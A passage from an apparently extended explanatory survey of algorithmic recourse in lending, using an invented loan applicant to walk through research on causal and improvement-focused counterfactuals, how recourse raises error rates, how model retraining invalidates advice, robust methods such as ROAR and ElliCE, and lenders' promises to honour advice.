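| Pay new money, keep the savings | $4,000 | $2,000 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Pay new money and all the savings | $2,667 | $0 | 33% | 1.0 |

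The last action needs a third less new money than the one before it. A search for the nearest file would not find it, because the action changes two features and moves one of them in the direction that lowers the score.

The new money could come from a pay rise. Ignoring tax, each extra $1,000 of yearly income adds 0.05 to the score directly, and another 0.3 if the applicant uses the first year's extra pay to reduce the card balance. A raise of about $3,430 would then be enough, while the counterfactual that changes only income requires a raise of $24,000.

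Recourse can also disappear once the audit tracks where the applicant's money goes. Under the looser limits in the previous audit, the invented applicant needed more money to reach the score of 1.05 than the $4,000 raise would bring in. Repaying $2,500 of card debt leaves $1,500 of the raise, so savings reach only $3,500. The score is then 2.2 + 0.35 − 1.65 = 0.9, and the lender refuses again.

### Approval without repayment

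The applicant could reach 40% card use more easily if the card company doubled the limit to $20,000. The $8,000 debt would then be 40% of the limit, the score would become 1.0 and the lender would approve the loan. Someone who repaid $4,000 would have the same file but less debt, and the lender wanted the score to predict whether a borrower will repay.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance (reversing the model's decision) from improvement (changing the real outcome the model tries to predict). They describe an action that brings acceptance without improvement as gaming. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops can hide a symptom and get a visitor in without making them less infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection itself.

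Ordinary counterfactuals can recommend changing a symptom, as with the cough drops. So can the causal method of Karimi and colleagues, because it models how features affect one another but leaves out the outcome. König and colleagues add the outcome to the causal model. Their method searches for the action that takes the least effort while giving at least a chosen chance of a good outcome, such as 95%. It considers only changes to the causes of the outcome, since changing a symptom doesn't affect the outcome.

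One version of the method needs the full causal equations and tailors its forecast to the individual. The other needs only the causal graph and estimates the average effect of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature the action doesn't affect. For a vaccination, that could mean matching people on postcode but not on symptoms, which the vaccine may change.

The person also needs the decision-maker to recognise the improvement. König and colleagues prove that an accurate model stays accurate after people change only the causes of the outcome, provided that the causal model leaves out no shared cause. They also derive a minimum for the chance of acceptance:

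chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

Here γ is the chance of a good outcome after the action, and t is the predicted chance of a good outcome needed for approval. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.9. If a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%, then t = 0.77, and with the same γ the minimum falls to about 0.78.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated datasets, so they knew the true effect of every action. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from signs of skill, such as activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more frequent contributions, and almost nobody who followed them became more skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience,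 which took more effort. Its advice also kept working when the researchers swapped the model for an equally accurate one trained on the same data, while the other methods' advice usually failed. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave the method the correct causal model.

A refused applicant may want more than to improve. König and colleagues point out that someone who suspects a model of using an irrelevant feature, such as country of origin, needs an explanation that would reveal this. Advice on becoming a better borrower would hide the problem. They also allow that gaming the model may be justified if its task is morally questionable.

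### Many people at the threshold

In one of the simulated datasets, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible, yet only about half of the people who followed causal recourse ended up with a good outcome. The method selects the action that leads to approval with the least effort, which usually brings the applicant only as far as the threshold, where the model predicts a 50% chance of a good outcome.

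Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, worked out what happens when many people move to the threshold. They define risk as the expected share of wrong decisions, counting both loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. In their basic setting, the model makes as few of these errors as possible, so it approves anyone at least as likely to repay as to default.

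At one extreme, the compliant case, applicants' real chance of repaying changes to match their new file. At the other, the defiant case, only the file changes. If 100 refused applicants each have a 90% chance of default and all follow the advice, about 90 would still be expected to default in the defiant case.

| | Loans | Expected defaults | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 0 | 0 | 10 |
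| Compliant | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Defiant | 100 | 90 | 90 |

In the compliant case, the lender makes five times as many mistakes even though every applicant has become a safer borrower. The model's predictions for these people were nearly certain before they acted, but acting moves them to the threshold, where its predictions can be no better than a coin toss. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse always raises the error rate of the best possible model if any refused people act on it, whether they are compliant or defiant. In a worked example with equal numbers of good and bad payers, the error rate rose from about 0.1 to 0.31 in the compliant case and to 0.5 in the defiant case, where the lender approves everyone.

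*Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) states in a plain-language summary that more people will default on average, which hurts both the lender and the applicants. The table supports this but doesn't show how much harm there is. Counting errors treats refusing a good customer as equal to lending to a defaulter. If both cost the lender the same, the profit from the 50 good loans in the compliant case offsets the loss on the 50 bad ones, and the lender breaks even. Of the applicants, 50 get a loan they can repay and 50 get a default on their record. The number of defaults also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 23%, as in the simulated Lending Club decisions, 23 of the 100 would default.

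Recourse can also reduce errors if the model is poor at judging the people it refuses. In the defiant case, the error rate rises only if at least half of the refused people who act would have defaulted. In the compliant case, that share must be slightly larger, depending on how far the model's threshold is from a true 50% chance. Fokkema and colleagues saw the difference in experiments on real credit data. Nobody knows whether a borrower with an altered file would repay, so they trained a separate model on part of the data and used its estimates to simulate repayment. All the experiments assumed the compliant case. The table gives error rates with Wachter's search.

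| Data | Model | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | Logistic regression | 27% | 40% |
| Home-equity loans | Gradient boosting | 19% | 21% |
| Home-equity loans | Largest neural network | 27% | 44% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 17% | 5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Gradient boosting | 7% | 7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Largest neural network | 6% | 6% |

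The small rise for gradient boosting on the home-equity data is within the margin of error, although a genetic search on the same data raised the rate from 20% to 35%. Only 7% of people in Give Me Some Credit are bad payers, so a lender that approved everyone would be wrong 7% of the time. The logistic regression was wrong more often because it refused many good payers, whom recourse then got approved. The results depend on the separate model's estimates for altered files, which may be unreliable where few real borrowers have similar figures.

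A lender that expects applicants to follow its advice can raise its cutoff in advance. Suppose everyone up to 0.5 points short of the invented lender's cutoff acts on the advice, and the lender raises the cutoff from 1 to 1.5. Applicants who score between 1 and 1.5, who would have been approved immediately under the old cutoff, now have to improve first, and those below 1 are too far from the new cutoff. The same people get loans as before. In the defiant case, their effort achieves nothing and the error rate stays the same. In the compliant case, they become safer borrowers, so the lender normally makes fewer mistakes, but they have to work for a loan they would have received anyway.

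Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. Much of the harm in the compliant case comes from advice that takes applicants only as far as the threshold, and improvement-focused advice can take them further. If the 100 applicants in the first table reached a 95% chance of repaying, the lender would expect five defaults, and so five wrong decisions, compared with ten without recourse. This would require more effort from each applicant and a causal model that the lender may not have.

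### Retraining on people who followed the advice

Sooner or later, applicants who followed the advice become part of the data from which the lender builds its next model. If thousands of them have raised their card limits, low card use will no longer go with low debt, and the new model will rely on it less. (Lenders also retrain for reasons that have nothing to do with the advice, which is the subject of the next section.)

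König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ask when advice remains valid after this kind of retraining. They prove that if the causal model leaves out no shared cause, the advice can fail for only two reasons. Either it changes an effect of the outcome, as with the GitHub profile, or an effect of the outcome influenced the decision or the choice of advice.

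Even advice that improves people can fail when the decision relies on an effect of the quality being predicted. In one of their examples, an employer accepts anyone more likely than not to be qualified. Half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified, compared with 45% of the rest. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active. The employer therefore refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree.

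A degree helps these applicants, but they also lack an unmeasured quality, the ability to work independently, so only 18% of them become qualified. Suppose they make up 20 of every 100 records in the new data. Of the other 80 people, 40 have a degree and 22 of those are qualified. With the 20 new degree holders, about four of whom are qualified, there are 60 people with degrees and about 26 of them are qualified. Because only 43% of people with degrees are now qualified, the new model refuses all of them, including those who had a degree from the start.

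Advice that changes only causes is safe under certain conditions. One is that the unmeasured influences, such as the applicant's mood on the day, are new with each application. Another is that the equations have a suitable form, such as a weighted sum of the causes plus a remainder.

The researchers compared the three methods in five artificial settings and one built from real data on college students' grades, where the task was to predict first-year results. After retraining, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% in the college setting. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change in any setting. The researchers had made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the comparison better shows how badly the other methods can fail than how often they do. They recommend that lenders and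 other decision-makers give advice only if it can improve the applicant's real qualifications.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, change the model as well as the advice. Their examples of gaming include opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They assume that the score is a weighted sum, that everyone follows the recommended action, and that the lender knows how each action affects both the features and the outcome. The lender then retrains the model on the changed data, and the process repeats.

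The researchers look for a stable model, one that retraining doesn't change. They prove that repeated retraining gets close to such a model if people's responses are weak enough. In tests on partly simulated and real credit data, models that accounted for causes gave applicants less reason to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. The requirement that responses be weak is restrictive, because the features people can change most easily are often the easiest to game.

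### A limited number of loans

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same but many refused applicants raise their scores. A lender with money for only 100 loans has to set its cutoff at the score of the hundredth-best applicant. If that score is 1 and 50 refused applicants raise theirs to exactly 1, there are 150 people for 100 loans, and the newcomers are tied with the lowest-scoring of the original 100.

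In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) studied what happens when a model scores everyone, a fixed share of them gets the resource, and the cutoff moves after people act. The study used six datasets, including German credit and Give Me Some Credit. When the advice was to reach the old cutoff, people spent effort and did hardly any better than if nobody had acted. Aiming higher worked better but took more effort. When Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units on Californian income data, the share of refused people who succeeded rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61.

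These success rates count only people whom the model refused at first. Because the number of places is fixed, each person who gets in displaces someone else. With places for 40% of applicants, at most two-thirds of the refused 60% could succeed, and only if every person accepted at first lost their place. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) therefore treats recourse as a problem of sharing limited capacity among everyone who seeks it.

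The benefits can be unequal. On a dataset of adults' incomes, Jabbari's method recommended action to 84% of the refused men who could have reached the old cutoff and 67% of the refused women who could have. It raised the men's acceptance rate by 23 percentage points and the women's by 11. The method's objective did not require it to treat the groups alike.

A lender can also promise that its advice will stay valid for a limited time. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) simulates rounds in which new candidates arrive, a fixed number are accepted and some give up. The program produces advice that should lead to acceptance within a set number of rounds. The simulated candidates are more likely to reapply if they have made more of the recommended changes or waited longer since their last application.

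How much this matters for credit depends on the lender. A bank that lends to anyone whose expected repayments cover the cost has no fixed number of loans to give, so approving one applicant doesn't reduce another's chances. Competition between applicants is a bigger concern for a subsidised scheme with a yearly budget or a small lender with little capital.

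## When the lender retrains its model

The invented applicant spends a year paying $4,000 off the card and applies again with card use of 40%, as the lender advised. The lender has since retrained its model on newer loans, in which heavy card users defaulted more often, and the weight on card use has changed from −0.03 to −0.035. The score is now 2.0 + 0.2 − 1.4 = 0.8, and the lender refuses again. The new model requires card use of about 34.3% or less. If the lender had suggested 34%, the applicant would have had to pay off another $600, but both models would have approved the loan, with scores of 1.18 under the old one and 1.01 under the new one.

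A retrained model may refuse an applicant who did everything the lender's explanation described, even though the explanation was correct on the day the lender gave it. Ferrario and Loi call this an "unfortunate counterfactual event". Lenders retrain whenever new data arrive or a model's predictions get worse.

### Advice from one model, judged by the next

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often retraining makes advice fail. They trained a model on one dataset and produced advice for everyone it refused, using Wachter's search, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues and, where a causal model was available, the causal search of Karimi and colleagues. They then trained a second model of the same type and settings on a changed version of the data, and counted how many of these people it would still refuse if they followed the advice.

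The credit test used two versions of the German data, with 900 applicants each. The second version corrects coding errors in the first, so the test imitates a lender that cleans up its records. The table gives the share of advice that failed.

| Model | Integer program | Wachter's search | Causal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Random forest | 35% | 36.8% | 96.1% |
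| Gradient boosting | 8% | 23.7% | 12.5% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | not tested |
| Large neural network | 0% | 0% | no advice found |

A smaller neural network produced no advice with any of the three methods. The extreme results for the support vector machine probably reflect a poor model, since the first version was right only 63% of the time and approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The numbers of people are also small, as the two failure rates for logistic regression correspond to 6 and 3 people out of 77. But accuracy did not predict the failures, because the random forest was 73% accurate both before and after the correction.

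The other tests used data from outside finance. To test a change over time, the researchers used bail decisions from 1978 and 1980. Logistic regression was 94% accurate on the earlier data and 95.4% accurate on the later data, yet at least 96% of its advice failed, while almost none of the advice from gradient boosting failed. To test a change of place, they compared pupils in Jordan and Kuwait, and at least 30% of the advice failed wherever a method found any. That comparison covers only 251 pupils and is unrealistic, because nobody would advise a Jordanian pupil and then grade the pupil with a Kuwaiti model. A lender that expands into a new region and retrains on all its customers would face a milder version of the same change.

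### Why the shortest advice is fragile

Rawal and colleagues also argue that advice fails after retraining because of how researchers search for it. They divide the change an applicant makes into the part that reaches the model's threshold and the part that goes beyond it. Retraining moves the threshold by an unpredictable amount, which they assume averages zero. If advice that asks for a larger change tends to take applicants further past the threshold, it is more likely to still work after the threshold moves. A search for the smallest change would then select the advice most likely to fail.

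For a model that computes a weighted sum, they derive a formula. Suppose the search overshoots the threshold by varying amounts, with the same chance of stopping at every step, and the average overshoot is 1/ρ. If the threshold then moves away from applicants by δ, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ)

If the cutoff rises by 0.2 points, 86% of the advice fails when the average overshoot is 0.1 points, and 39% fails when it is 0.4 points. For other kinds of model, the researchers give the same expression as a minimum if the whole boundary moves by the same amount.

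The argument depends on longer advice ending further beyond the threshold, which it doesn't always do. For the invented applicant, raising savings to $14,000 is a change of 4 deviations, against 1.6 for cutting card use to 40%, but both end at a score of exactly 1. With the new weight on card use, the savings route scores 2.0 + 1.4 − 2.8 = 0.6, below the card route's 0.8, because the applicant still has all the debt that the new model penalises more heavily. A longer route protects the applicant only if it leaves a margin above the cutoff or relies less on the weights that change.

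The direction of the change matters too. In artificial data that the researchers could alter by chosen amounts, some shifts invalidated all the advice, while others in the opposite direction invalidated none. If a lender relaxes its standards, the advice it gave earlier applicants still works.

### The same data and a different network

Advice can fail even when the data barely change. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, generated counterfactuals and checked them against 100 further networks. In one set of tests, each new network was trained on the same data minus one randomly chosen record. In the other, the data were identical and only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, differed.

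The table shows the share of counterfactuals, found by minimising the plain sum of changes, that failed on the new networks. The last columns show the results after the researchers applied their remedy, Stable Neighbor Search.

| Data | One record removed | New seed | New seed, with remedy | Distance | Distance, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41% | 56% | 7% | 1.33 | 3.40 |
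| Home-equity loans | 30% | 43% | 0% | 0.24 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30% | 78% | 4% | 1.56 | 3.50 |

Removing one record or changing the random seed gives the lender no new information about who repays. Yet on the Taiwanese data, a refused applicant who had followed the advice would more likely than not have been refused again after a change of seed.

Advising larger changes did not reliably solve the problem. Black and colleagues prove that, even in a simple network, moving further past one decision boundary can bring a person closer to another. In their experiments, the distance of a counterfactual explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on the home-equity data and 5% on each of the other two credit datasets. Their remedy starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a file that the network approves with high confidence and around which its output changes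 slowly. To limit computation, the program adds up the network's output at ten points on the line between an all-zero file and each candidate, then picks the candidate with the highest total. The resulting advice was far more stable, but it was two to seven times as far from the applicant's original file as the advice it replaced.

A lender can avoid this particular problem by using a simpler model such as logistic regression, which normally ends up with the same weights each time it is trained on the same data, whatever the random seed. In the home-equity test by Mc Grath and colleagues, logistic regression was also slightly more accurate than the neural network.

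### Preparing for the worst model in a range

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, a method that builds retraining into the search. Wachter's formula adds a penalty for missing the wanted decision to the distance from the applicant's real file. ROAR calculates the penalty with the least favourable model in a chosen range:

minimise over x″: max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x″; w + δ), approval) + λ × cost(x, x″)

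Here x is the real file, x″ the advice, w the model's weights, and Δ the set of changes to the weights that the advice should survive. The program finds the change in the weights that most damages the current advice, adjusts the advice to do better against that change, and repeats both steps until the result settles. If the model is not a weighted sum, the program uses the weighted sum that LIME fits instead.

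Suppose each of the invented lender's weights could move by up to 10% in either direction. The worst weights for the applicant are 0.045 for income, 0.09 for savings and −0.033 for card use. An applicant who changes only card use then needs 1.8 + 0.18 − 0.033 × card use to be at least 1, so card use must fall to 29.7%. That takes $5,030 of repayments instead of $4,000. Most of the extra repayment makes up for the 0.22 points the applicant loses on income and savings.

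Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the two versions of the German data and on records of 2,102 small-business loans in California from 1989 to 2012. For the California data, they trained the second model on later loans. The table compares ROAR with Wachter's search. Cost is the sum of the changes after scaling, and validity is the share of the advice that led to approval under the second model.

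| Data | Model | Wachter: cost | Wachter: validity | ROAR: cost | ROAR: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| German credit | Neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Small-business loans | Logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Small-business loans | Neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |

On the German data, robust advice required about three times as much change. On the business loans with logistic regression, it required less change than the advice from Wachter's search, but that search had not found the smallest change that would work. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues found advice that required a change of 1.50, but only 16% of it still worked after retraining. With the neural network and the German data, 22% of ROAR's advice failed on the original model, before any retraining.

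The failure rates for ordinary advice vary greatly between studies. Upadhyay and colleagues found that 46% of the advice from Wachter's method for logistic regression failed after the German data were corrected, while Rawal and colleagues found a rate of 3.9% using the same method, type of model and data. Upadhyay's figure is an average over five parts of the data, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Neither figure reliably estimates the failure rate a lender should expect.

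Upadhyay and colleagues prove a limit on how much larger the changes ROAR recommends can be than those in ordinary advice. The limit is too loose to be reassuring, because at 95% confidence one of its terms alone is about 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two files. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that distances this large do occur. For a neural network, the average change ROAR recommends could be larger than the distance between the two most different people in the dataset. Changes that large survive retraining, but an applicant can't act on them.

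### Models that are almost equally accurate

With ROAR, someone has to decide how far the model's weights might move. ElliCE, the method by Turbal and colleagues described earlier, takes that range from the data. Many sets of weights can fit a lender's records almost equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. The lender could switch to any of them without a noticeable loss of accuracy, so advice should hold for all of them.

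Listing every such model is impossible, so ElliCE approximates the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the trained weights θ̂. It contains every set of weights θ for which

½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

H is a table of numbers that describes how quickly the model's error grows as the weights move away from θ̂ in each direction, and ε is the extra error the lender is willing to consider. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data pin down well and wide in directions they leave uncertain. The program then looks for the closest file x′ that even the least favourable model in the ellipsoid would approve. Turbal and colleagues show that this condition reduces to a single inequality:

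θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the ordinary score, t is the score needed for approval, and the square root is the safety margin. Because the program doesn't have to search for the worst model, it took less than two seconds per person on every dataset timed, compared with about four minutes for a competing method on the home-equity data.

For the invented applicant, suppose again that each weight could be off by 10% and that the errors are unrelated. At card use of 32.5%, the ordinary score is 1.225 and the margin is √(0.2² + 0.02² + 0.0975²), or about 0.223. Subtracting the margin leaves a score just over 1. The applicant has to repay $4,750, compared with $5,030 in the ROAR calculation, because an ellipsoid has no corners and so excludes models in which every weight takes its least favourable value at once.

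Turbal and colleagues prove that the advice is valid for every model in the ellipsoid, and that a larger ε always increases the distance if the applicant already had to change something. Their experiments show how large this increase can be. They tested advice for a neural network on the home-equity data against three collections of alternative models, each within 10% of the original's training error. They counted advice as robust only if every model in the collection approved it. T:Rex is an earlier method that favours counterfactuals in regions where the network's output is stable.

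| Alternative models | ElliCE: robust | ElliCE: distance | T:Rex: robust | T:Rex: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with new seeds | 100% | 3.53 | 83% | 3.12 |
| Weights disturbed at random | 100% | 4.91 | 1% | 3.07 |
| Weights disturbed to do the most damage | 100% | 5.06 | 0% | 2.77 |

Counterfactuals had to be 43% farther from the original input to withstand the most damaging model changes than to withstand retraining with new random seeds. The gap between methods was much smaller on the German data, where T:Rex was robust in at least 97% of cases at similar distances. The benefit of ElliCE to a lender therefore depends on how well the lender's data determine the model.

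One refused applicant in the German data wanted 10,127 marks over 48 months. With age and other unchangeable features fixed, ElliCE recommended borrowing 7,073 marks, 30% less, over about 35 months and registering a telephone.

The guarantee covers models that fit the old data nearly as well as the current model does. Retraining after a recession can produce a model that fits the new data well but the old data badly, and such a model can lie far outside the ellipsoid. Turbal and colleagues also trained the alternative models on a separate part of each dataset, and ElliCE still matched or beat its rivals, but two parts of one dataset resemble each other more than loans made before and after a downturn do. For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers changes only in the last layer. It is also an approximation, so it may leave out some models that are nearly as accurate.

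### Missing the target by a little

Even if the model doesn't change, an applicant who falls slightly short of the advice can be refused. If the invented applicant reaches card use of 41% instead of 40%, a difference of $100, the score is 0.97 and the lender refuses the loan. If applicants' actual card use varies around their target with a standard deviation of 2 points, half of those who aim for 40% will end up above it. Aiming for 36.7% reduces that share to 5% but requires another $330.

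*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) introduces PROBE, a method that lets the user control this trade-off by choosing an acceptable chance of failure. PROBE then searches for advice that meets it. Accepting a higher chance leads to advice that requires smaller changes. The paper compares PROBE with ROAR and with a related method that guards against uncertainty in the applicant's data. When the model was a weighted sum, advice from these two methods rarely failed under small simulated errors, but it required changes up to ten times as large as those PROBE advised. Neither method was reliable for neural networks.

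*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* studies a similar problem, in which people carry out a series of steps imperfectly. ROAR's advice was almost always valid for weighted-sum models, but it changed at least half of the features and was up to 30 times as far from the starting point as the advice from the paper's own method. Some of that gap arises because ROAR also protects against retraining, which the paper's method doesn't aim to do. Both studies simulate the errors, so the results show how well the methods work at a given level of error, but not how far real borrowers stray from the advice.

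Small misses are also the easiest failures for a lender to prevent without mathematics. It can add a margin to the target it sends the applicant, and say so: "We would have approved you at 40%. Aim for 36% to be safe."

### When the applicant's circumstances drift

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, keep the model fixed and let economic conditions change. Paying off debt can take months and a degree takes years, and in that time prices, wages and interest rates move. The invented applicant repays $4,000, but everyday costs add $25 a month to the card balance. After a year, card use is 43% and the score is 0.91. The advice didn't account for the monthly increase, which would have continued whatever the applicant did.

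The researchers simulated applicants whose features follow such trends and checked the advice after 50 time steps. More of the advice failed as the trend grew stronger, including advice from methods designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant's data. They also prove that nobody can calculate the best advice for one individual in advance unless the future is fully predictable. In the causal method described earlier, the program works out an applicant's personal remainder from the current file and keeps it fixed. If chance events produce a new remainder every month, today's remainder is of little use for predicting next year's.

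De Toni and colleagues therefore forecast how the features of similar people will change and choose an action that should work at the time the applicant expects to finish it. For the invented applicant, this would mean repaying $4,300 instead of $4,000. The method depends on an accurate forecast, and the events that hurt borrowers most, such as a sudden recession, are the hardest to forecast.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* trains a program to give competing candidates advice that should hold for a set number of rounds. One part of the program learns which score candidates should aim for, and another works out how each can reach it. The training rewards the share of people who succeed after following the advice. Because the program could maximise that share by giving advice so hard that only a few certain winners complete it, the training also rewards the share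 of refused candidates who carry out the advice and reapply.

### A promise from the lender

All these methods protect the applicant by requiring more effort. Wachter and colleagues instead proposed putting the risk on the lender, which could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period, even if the model has changed. The lender would only need to keep a record of its advice to compare with the applicant's new file. The invented applicant could then stop at 40% and be sure of the loan.

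The promise costs the lender money when the old model was wrong. Suppose 100 applicants follow the lender's advice, and the lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. The old model predicted that 90 would repay, for a profit of $40,000. The retrained model predicts 75, for a loss of $50,000. If the new model is right, keeping the promise costs the lender an average of $500 per loan. Ferrario and Loi suggest covering such costs with higher interest on safer loans, and charging 1,000 other borrowers an extra $50 each would recover the $50,000.

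In normal times, a lender can absorb mistakes like this. Ferrario and Loi worry most about a sudden downturn, when many promises become unprofitable at once. They argue that if every lender kept every promise, the losses could bring down the credit system and nobody could borrow. But a lender that secretly plans to break its promises in a crisis deceives the people who rely on them. They therefore propose that lenders state the limits in advance, for example by putting an expiry date on their advice or announcing that the promise lapses if a published economic index falls by more than a given amount. If the condition depends on confidential figures, such as the lender's own losses, an independent auditor should be able to check them.

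Ferrario and Loi also consider a lender that keeps a fixed proportion of its promises. This limits the losses, but the lender still refuses some people who did what it asked, and nobody can say beforehand who they will be. They argue that the good consequences can justify this, but that it still violates the duty to keep promises unless the lender discloses the odds. A bank might say that it expects to honour its advice in 90% of cases, in 70% under certain economic conditions, and that it guarantees nothing under others. Applicants could then decide how much effort the advice is worth. These figures are illustrative, and a lender would need several years of records on its own advice before it could honestly state its own.

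To make promises easier to keep, Ferrario and Loi propose adding past advice to the training data. Each altered file is labeled as a borrower who repaid, so the new model tends to approve it. This can cost the lender more than keeping the promises would. Suppose that 1,000 real borrowers had files like the one the lender recommended, and 70% of them repaid. A lender that requires a 77% chance of repayment would refuse such applicants. If it adds 500 recommended files labeled as repaid, the apparent repayment rate rises to 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%. The model then approves everyone with a similar file, including people the lender never promised anything. Keeping a separate list of promises would limit the losses to loans made to people who received one.

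A lender that must keep its word has a reason to give more cautious advice, or none at all, and Ferrario and Loi accept that withholding counterfactuals is ethically permissible. A lender can also combine robust advice with a promise. If the invented lender recommends 34% and guarantees the result for a year, the applicant pays off $600 more than the old model required. If the weight then moves to −0.035, the applicant still qualifies under the new model. If it moves to −0.04, the applicant scores only 0.84, and the lender must approve a loan that the new model would refuse.

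## What a correct explanation can hide

The advice in the last two sections failed because something changed, such as the applicant's other figures, the lender's model or the economy. A true explanation can also mislead when nothing changes. Suppose a second invented lender uses the same formula as the first but also refuses anyone whose card use is below 20%, because the few such borrowers in its records repaid badly. Both lenders refuse the invented applicant, and both can truthfully write, "Had your card use been 40%, we would have approved your loan." If the applicant then pays off the whole card, the score rises to 2.2, and the first lender approves the loan but the second refuses it.

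### Three things applicants infer

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses them a loan and suggests a balance of $14,000. The applicant plans to raise their income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. But the model approved an application with a balance of $14,000, an age of 32 and an income of $50,000, and the new application will have a different age and income.

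The plan assumes that a larger improvement does no harm and that other features can change while the applicant saves. Günther and colleagues add that applicants are likely to assume that similar people would get the same advice. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the related point that people extend an explanation of one case to others and become overconfident.

Each assumption corresponds to a condition on the model. Below, f is the model's score, t is the score needed for approval, x₀ is the applicant's file and x_C is the counterfactual.

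- **Monotonicity.** Starting from the counterfactual, or from any file in a chosen set of approved files around it, a further increase in feature j never loses the approval: f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ is one unit of that feature.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** There are limits l and u on every feature, with l < x_C < u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every file x between them.
- **Stability around the input.** There are limits l and u with l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every file x between them. The model refuses everyone in this range and would approve all of them after the same change.

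The first invented lender's advice is monotone, since any card use below 40% also leads to approval. But it isn't stable, because the score at 40% is exactly 1, so a file with one dollar less income would be refused.

If the lender recommends 34% instead, as in the previous section, approval is certain for any income above $38,000, savings above $1,500 and card use below 35%. The advice also becomes stable around the input. The lender now refuses anyone with an income of $38,000 to $50,000, savings of $1,500 to $4,000 and card use of 75% to 81%, and would approve them if they cut card use by the same 46 points. With the second lender, the stable range for card use would be only 20% to 35%.

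Trained models can break these conditions without anyone intending it. The gradient boosting model described earlier, which would have approved one applicant at 66% card use but not at 55%, was not monotone. Similar applicants can also get the same decision for different reasons, as Popoola and Sheppard (2025) point out in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*

### One file and nothing around it

A plain counterfactual is still true of a model that breaks all three conditions, because it describes only the model's decision on one altered file and not on neighbouring files. Anyone can confirm that decision by submitting the altered file.

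Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a mathematical test. If an applicant knows only the decision on their own file, many models could have made it. An explanation rules out the models that contradict it. The researchers draw a random sample of people and ask which combinations of predictions for them are still possible. They call the explanation informative if, with probability above zero, it rules out a combination that was possible before the explanation.

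The theorem in the paper on explanation cards applies this test to models whose score can be any continuous function. A counterfactual that is neither stable nor stable around the input is uninformative, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points. For any set of predictions on the sample, some model therefore makes all of them and also approves the counterfactual. Either kind of stability makes the explanation informative, because it determines the decision for a range of files.

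Monotonicity alone determines the decision only for files on a line, such as those with an income of exactly $40,000, savings of exactly $2,000 and card use below 40%. A random person's file practically never falls on that line.

The 2025 paper identifies other ways to make a counterfactual informative.

- **A simple model.** A decision tree that asks at most three questions sorts people into at most eight groups. Without the explanation, the tree might refuse all eight. With it, the applicant knows that at least one group gets approval.
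- **A limit on how fast the score changes.** Suppose the invented lender reports that a file with card use of 34% scores 1.18, and that a change of one deviation never moves the score by more than 0.75. Every file within 0.24 deviations of that one must then score at least 1.
- **A guarantee that no closer file works.** The nearest approval for the invented applicant, at 40% card use, is 1.6 deviations away. If the lender guarantees this, the applicant knows that a pay rise of less than $19,200 would not be enough without other changes.

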